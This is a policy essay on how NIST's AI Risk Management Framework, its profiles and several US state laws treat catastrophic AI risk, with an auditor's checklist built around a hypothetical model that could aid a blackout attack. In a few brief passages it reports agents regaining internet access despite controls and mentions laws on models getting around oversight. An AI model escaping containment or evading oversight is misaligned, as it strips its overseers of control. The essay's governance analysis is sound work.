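The draft mentions stopping in a few places, though none is as broad as the stopping provision. If a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, NIST says the developer should "adjust or halt further development" when the risk of theft before release rises, until that risk is under control. An appendix also lists stopping development as an example mitigation. NIST's wording on release is milder. It says a company that cannot manage the risk adequately should determine whether to modify or delay the deployment, but does not mention cancelling it.

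NIST's most valuable addition for extreme risk is the margin of safety, a buffer in case the real risk is higher than the estimate. NIST suggests a larger margin for risks that are "more severe or less certain", and the blackout is both. The top of model A's original range was 100 times its best estimate, so a margin of 100 would be reasonable. With that margin, even if two safeguards brought the best estimate down to the limit, the developer would have to treat the risk as 100 times the limit and hold the release.

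NIST does not say how large a margin should be, and the only limit it gives for comparison is the organisation's own tolerance. It gives an increase in expected benefits as an example of what could change that tolerance. A developer could therefore add a generous margin and then raise its limit because the model had become more profitable.

The draft's advice on testing also fills some of the gaps in MEASURE. NIST recommends testing throughout training, trying to get the model's best performance, and making the red team's job easier where real attackers would have more time or skill than the team does. The draft's measurement objective includes avoiding harm from the tests.

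An appendix on chemical and biological misuse comes closest to describing a catastrophe. One example scenario is the release of an agent that "could seed an epidemic or pandemic". NIST suggests choosing scenarios of different sizes and comparing them on severity, on how much the model adds, and on how likely it is to help an attacker past a particular obstacle. Severity includes deaths, economic damage and harm that spreads beyond the first release. NIST gives no levels or numbers for these criteria, so two companies could still describe the same pandemic differently.

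In the appendix, NIST also suggests that developers and government agencies pool their knowledge. This is useful for extreme risks because developers know what their models can do, while agencies know more about who might attempt an attack. For model A, the agencies' knowledge could replace part of the developer's guess about human intentions, but agencies would have to be willing to share it, and they keep some of it secret.

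NIST's suggestion to consider the draft alongside SP 800-30, its 2012 guide, could undo much of this, because the guide's sample grid rates the blackout as a low risk.

### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models

The most relevant profile from outside NIST is the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Anthony Barrett, Brandie Nonnecke, Dan Hendrycks and five colleagues. Foundation models are large models that others adapt for many purposes, so model A is one. Barrett and Hendrycks also worked on the 2022 paper that adapted NIST's impact scale. The 2025 text is version 1.1. CITRIS, the University of California research institute that houses one of the groups involved, describes it as the first annual update in its announcement *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*.

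The profile's abstract describes it as "adapting and building on the generic voluntary guidance" in the AI RMF and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. It is strongest where NIST's generative AI profile offers no guidance. Under MAP 1.5, the Berkeley researchers advise developers to set risk tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. Under MAP 5.1, they advise developers to assess whether a model could have severe or catastrophic effects, and under MANAGE 1.1, to use the results in deciding whether to proceed, including with major stages of development.

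If Model A's developer followed these three steps in order, they would bring the blackout to the managers' attention before training finished. The steps also put the word "catastrophic" next to a subcategory, which NIST never does in the Core. But the developer still sets the threshold, so a company that wanted to proceed could follow every step and choose a limit of 1 in 1,000.

### The critical infrastructure profile

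NIST's next profile is for the operators of systems such as power grids and water supplies. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page outline dated 7 April, describes what the profile should contain. It lists "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation" as stringent requirements. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. The outline's examples include robots with backup safety systems and software that warns human supervisors when conditions worsen.

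A profile for grid operators would focus on grid-balancing software, which could start with lower priority under section 1.2.3. Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require, so a grid company could refuse to buy a controller that does not fail safely.

It would do less about model A, because the operators there are the victims of an attack by somebody else's model. The note refers to "high-stakes environments" but does not describe a disaster, a scale of harm, a limit or a reason to stop. These omissions are normal for an outline, and a later draft may address them.

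No draft of the profile had appeared by early December 2026. NIST invited comments until 6 October on the TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems, but that framework covers evaluation in general. The practices on control incidents that NIST issued with two security agencies that month include conditions for shutting down and restarting, but these apply to agents in training, not to infrastructure.

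### What each document adds

| Document | Extreme harm | Scale or limit | When to stop | Gap in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | No scale, and the organisation sets its own thresholds | A plan to halt when risk is unacceptable | No numbered item repeats the stopping provision |
| NIST's draft AI 800-1 | CBRN weapons, pandemics, cyberattacks | Factors for judging severity, and a margin of safety of no fixed size | Halt development if theft is too likely, and modify or delay a risky release | MAP 5.1 does not say which likelihood to estimate or how to allow for uncertainty |
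| The Berkeley profile | Catastrophic effects in general | The developer sets thresholds | Through the decision to proceed | MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 1.1 do not mention catastrophic harm |
| Sheh and Stanley's concept note | None | None | None | Failing safely is a single clause in MEASURE 2.6 |

None of NIST's documents sets a limit for extreme harm or defines severity levels that distinguish a disaster that kills 50 people from one that kills 100,000. Developers still have to take these from other fields, such as aviation, or write their own.

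### Should this content stay outside the framework?

There are good reasons to leave extreme harm to profiles. Advice on pathogens would not help most of the framework's users, such as a clinic that uses three purchased AI tools. Technical findings also go out of date. If NIST's 2024 conclusion about chatbots and biological attacks became outdated, it would do more damage in a general framework than in a profile that NIST can update separately. Groups outside NIST can also write profiles, as the Berkeley researchers did, without getting hundreds of organisations to agree on the text.

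The science may also be too immature for firm rules. In comments on the first draft of the misuse guidance, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that NIST should recognise the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk and label practices "aspirational" where it cannot offer technical guidance. Its members stand to benefit from lighter expectations, but its point about measurement is fair, and NIST concedes in the second draft that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully. Still, "aspirational" would be a poor label for the margin of safety or the threat profile, because developers can apply both now and poor measurement is a reason to use them.

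The main objection is that voluntary guidance added to a voluntary framework reaches only the companies that were already willing to follow it. Members of the Berkeley team hold this view of their own field, and in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, they call for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, are mandatory for developers of general-purpose models, and are enforced by regulators with the authority and money to do so.

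Suppose five developers each sell a model like A, and each model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout a year. Together they create a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000. If four of them follow the guidance and reduce the chance from their models to 1 in a million each, the total falls to about 1 in 9,600. Voluntary guidance has then removed almost four-fifths of the risk, which is worthwhile. But the fifth developer's model accounts for 96 per cent of the remaining risk, and the total is still more than 100 times the limit for a single model. The benefit is smaller if attackers who cannot get past the safeguards switch to the fifth developer's model.

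An unwilling company may have to follow a profile if someone with power over it adopts the profile. A bank could write the margin of safety into its contract with model A's developer, an insurer could ask for the threat profiles, and a legislature could make the plan to halt a legal duty. Using the profiles would save them from drafting the text from scratch. But a law or contract that refers only to "the AI RMF" would not include the profiles, so a developer could comply using version 1.0 alone.

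NIST could keep the details in profiles and add one outcome to the Core stating that the organisation has determined whether its system could cause harm above a stated size and, if so, has applied the relevant profile. The makers of a music app could quickly rule out such harm, while model A's developer would have to apply the profile.

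## Checking whether an organisation has applied the framework to extreme risk

Suppose a bank is about to buy access to model A, and the developer describes its risk management as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". The bank's auditor wants to know whether that covers the blackout. Under version 1.0, still current in early December 2026, the claim could be true even if nobody at the developer had discussed a blackout.

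### Why the claim proves so little

In its introduction to the Core, NIST writes that some organisations may choose among the categories and subcategories, while others may apply them all. Model A's developer could leave out MAP 1.5 (risk tolerance), MAP 5.1 (likelihood and magnitude), MEASURE 1.1 (what to measure), MEASURE 2.6 (proof of safety) and MANAGE 1.1 (whether to proceed). It would still apply 67 of the 72 subcategories, or 93 per cent, but not most of those that matter for extreme harm.

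A developer could apply all 72 subcategories and still set a very high risk tolerance or rate the risk of the blackout as low. An auditor who compared its file with the Core's wording would find nothing wrong.

Industry groups see this freedom as a strength. In the February 2026 letter reported by ABA Banking Journal, nine associations praised the framework's "common language" and its voluntary, non-prescriptive approach, which they said gives companies the flexibility to work across jurisdictions. A shared vocabulary helps a buyer and a supplier in different countries understand each other, but two companies can define "risk tolerance" the same way and still set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

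The Core also calls for documentation in only 37 of its 72 subcategories. The share is highest under MAP (15 of 18) and lowest under GOVERN (3 of 19) and MANAGE (4 of 13). Several of the outcomes that matter most for extreme harm do not mention a record, including MEASURE 2.6, MANAGE 1.1 and MANAGE 2.4, which covers switching a system off. A company could therefore document its system's purpose in detail without recording who approved its release.

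Auditors should also check which text they are using. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), an unofficial copy in an online database of AI laws and policies, omits the framework's first chapter, which contains the stopping provision. An audit plan based on this copy would therefore miss NIST's advice to stop. The copy does include chapter 3, where NIST writes that the decision to "commission or deploy" a system should rest on an assessment of its risks, impacts, costs and benefits. That advice applies to the bank as well as the developer.

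### The documents to ask for

The auditor should ask for evidence specifically about the blackout. The table below uses model A as its example, but the same requests would work for any system that could cause extreme harm.

| Document | Place in the framework | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of scope | Introduction to the Core | "We follow the AI RMF" | The version, the systems covered, and each subcategory left out, with a reason |
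| List of impacts | MAP 1.1 and 5.1 | Wrong answers, privacy complaints, bad publicity | Also a regional blackout, who would die in it and how an attacker could use the model to cause it |
| Ratings and the scale behind them | GOVERN 1.3, MAP 5.1 | "Low", or a colour | Up to 100,000 deaths, a range for the annual probability, and the evidence for each end |
| Maximum risk tolerance | MAP 1.5 | "We have little appetite for safety risk" | A yearly probability for an event of this size, covering every product built on the model, and the estimate that must meet it |
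| List of unmeasured risks | MEASURE 1.1 | A blank page | The number of likely attackers, the figure assumed, and the effect if it is ten times too low |
| Proof of safety | MEASURE 2.6 | The average share of harmful requests blocked | Results of sustained attacks by independent testers, including the ones that succeeded |
| Go/no-go record | MANAGE 1.1, GOVERN 2.3 | "Management approved the release" | The names, the date, the estimate and limit they saw, and any objections |
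| Notice of remaining risk | MANAGE 1.4 | A warning label for customers | Also what the developer told grid operators and the authorities |
| Conditions for stopping and resuming | Section 1.2.3, MANAGE 2.4 | "We will take appropriate action" | The triggers, the person who can order a halt, what stops, and the tests to pass before restarting |

A strong answer can be short. The maker of a music app could explain in two sentences why its product could not plausibly cause mass deaths, and the auditor could move on without needing a range of probabilities.

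A developer of a general-purpose model should always have something to put on the list of unmeasured risks, even if it is only the number of likely attackers. If the list is empty, the team probably either did not look for gaps or treated an unmeasured risk as a small one.

Auditors need to check the ratings most closely. The developer's file might list the blackout, rate it low, state that managers may accept low risks, and record that they accepted this one. These records are consistent, but the decision to accept the risk is justified only if the low rating is right. The auditor has to ask for the number of deaths and the probability used to produce the rating. If the developer never wrote them down, the auditor cannot check the rating and should not rely on it.

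Dates matter nearly as much, because they show whether the developer set its limit before testing. If the limit rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a week before release, the auditor should ask what the developer had learned. New evidence about attackers might justify a different probability estimate, but it would not explain why the developer was now willing to accept a thousand times more risk.

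The auditor could also ask for a case in which the limit changed a decision, such as a release the company delayed or a feature it removed. A young company may not have such a case, and a careful company may have designed its products to stay well inside the limit. But if a developer has approved dozens of releases of increasingly capable models without changing any of them, its limit may be too loose to affect its decisions.

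A developer may refuse to share some of this. Section 3.4 of the framework partly supports a refusal, since it advises considering the need to protect proprietary information, and full test results could help an attacker. The developer could let the auditor read the sensitive documents on its premises, or supply redacted copies with a reason for each redaction. If it refuses both, the bank can follow the Playbook's suggestion under MAP 4.2 and treat the obstruction as a sign of increased risk. A small customer with little bargaining power should ask for the go/no-go record first, since a good one will include the estimate, the limit and the names.

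Well-documented controls may still not work. OpenAI had procedures for security incidents in July 2026, and its agents regained internet access anyway. The auditor should therefore watch at least one control in operation. For example, the auditor could ask the person named in the file to order a halt on a test copy of the model, and time how long the halt takes.

### Is a checklist fair?

A developer could correctly object that, as a matter of compliance, NIST never wrote the list the auditor is using. NIST presents neither the Core's actions nor the Playbook as a checklist, so an auditor should not report that a company has "failed" the AI RMF because it lacks a document on that list. But the bank is asking whether the developer has dealt with the blackout. If the developer replies that NIST did not require it to, its claim of alignment gives the bank no reason to buy.

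The financial sector has already turned the framework into something closer to an audit tool. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes the work of a partnership led by the US Treasury, which included executives from more than 100 financial institutions and announced its work in February 2026. The partnership kept NIST's four functions and added 230 controls beneath them, about three for every subcategory in the Core. A reference guide explains each control and gives examples of "effective evidence" that an organisation has put it in place. For instance, one control calls for procedures to check that AI systems comply with the law, including audits and impact assessments, and an examiner can ask to see the assessments.

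These controls are also voluntary, and they are for banks, insurers, investment firms and their suppliers. But they show that the Core's general wording can support specific requests for evidence. For extreme harm, the auditor needs evidence that a limit is low enough as well as evidence that a control exists.

### Laws that refer to the framework

A company that misuses the phrase "aligned with the AI RMF" does not break any NIST rule. The claim can still matter under state law, but the laws that refer most explicitly to NIST's work do the least to address extreme harm.

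| Law | Role of the AI RMF | Effect for the organisation | Bearing on extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | Following NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework supports a defence | It can avoid liability for violations it finds itself | Slight |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Following the AI RMF would have supported a defence | None, because the Act never took effect | None |
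| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | No reward for following the framework | None |
| Montana, Right to Compute Act | Operators must consider the latest version | It helps them meet a duty to write a risk policy | Direct, but weak |
| California, SB 53 | Not named, but developers must describe their approach to national standards | False statements can bring penalties | Direct |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Independent audits from 2028 | Direct |

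Texas has the most detailed provision. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The AI RMF itself should qualify as such a framework. The chapter does not define substantial compliance, which is a problem because the profile consists of 212 optional suggestions. A company that finds the violation through red teaming or other testing has the same protection even if it follows no framework.

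The defence has little to do with model A, because the Texas bans are mostly about intent. They prohibit, for example, developing a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm others, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Model A's developer has no such aim. The law also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, and the attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty over a system the company has not deployed.

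Even so, the Texas attorney general can demand some useful documents after a complaint, including the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and a description of the monitoring after release. The list does not include a maximum tolerance or a go/no-go record, though the attorney general may ask for other documents reasonably needed for the investigation.

A supplier that advertises alignment with the AI RMF as legal protection in Colorado is relying on a law that never took effect. The state's 2024 Act offered a defence to companies that followed a framework such as the AI RMF and also found and fixed their violations, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) both report that the replacement removes the defence, and the latter gives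 January 2027 as the new law's effective date. Neither law would have helped with extreme harm, since the old Act was about discrimination and the new one covers automated decisions about individuals, in areas such as jobs, loans and housing.

Montana's law comes much closer to the subject. It requires an organisation that uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of the AI RMF (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, 2025). Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, notes that the policy may draw on an international standard or another recognised framework instead.

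This covers software that runs a power grid, where a failure could be disastrous, but the operator has to write the policy only "after deploying the system". The policy should inform the decision to deploy, but by then the operator has already made it. "Considers" is also a weak requirement, because an operator could consider the stopping provision and reject it.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original Montana bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement but kept the requirement for a policy. An operator that reads the whole Core will find much the same ability in MANAGE 2.4, but may leave it out. An inspector in Montana should therefore ask for a demonstration of manual control as well as the policy.

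Texas and Montana laws refer to the newest version of NIST's text, so a NIST revision could change what they cover without a vote in either legislature. If NIST shortened the stopping provision, a Montana operator would have less to consider. A claim of alignment should therefore include the version number and the date of the assessment. The date matters more for the Playbook, because NIST planned to update it about twice a year.

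### What developers must publish about their own limits

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). That section does not mention NIST. The AI RMF is an obvious candidate, but the developer chooses which standards and practices to discuss.

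Summaries of the law tend to make this duty sound stricter than it is. The Governor of California (2025) described it as a duty to explain how the company "has incorporated" standards, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as a duty to show alignment with them. Under the statute's looser wording, a developer that said it had studied the AI RMF, found it too general for catastrophic risk and relied on its own tests would arguably have described its approach. That answer might be more useful to an auditor than a bare claim of alignment, because the auditor would know where to look.

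The same section requires the developer to describe how it defines the thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company sets those thresholds itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks built on their own capability thresholds before California passed the law. When such a framework cites the AI RMF, an auditor should check whether the citation is tied to a limit. The auditor can test a maximum stated under MAP 1.5, but learns almost nothing from "informed by the NIST AI RMF" in a list of influences.

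SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if SB 53 covered model A's developer and the developer promised in its framework to apply MAP 1.5 to every model, it would have to do so. A large developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that violations carry civil penalties. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible, and a vague claim of alignment is hard to prove false.

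The law's publication duties are probably more useful to an auditor than its penalties. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to raise a published limit quietly. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years.

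The law also covers more than the AI RMF's outcomes for deployed systems. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around its oversight. An official investigating a case like the July 2026 break-in could ask for both descriptions, although OpenAI's tests might not count as extensive internal use.

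Illinois will add a requirement for outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that defines catastrophic-risk thresholds and describes how they incorporate national and international standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, and the law is broadly in line with California's and New York's. The firm expects developers to treat the three laws as a national standard in practice.

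Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Such audits could catch a developer that ignores its own rules, but they will do less about rules that are too permissive, because the developer still writes the thresholds. If model A's developer published a limit of 1 in 1,000 and kept to it, an auditor who checked only for compliance would have to report that the developer complied.
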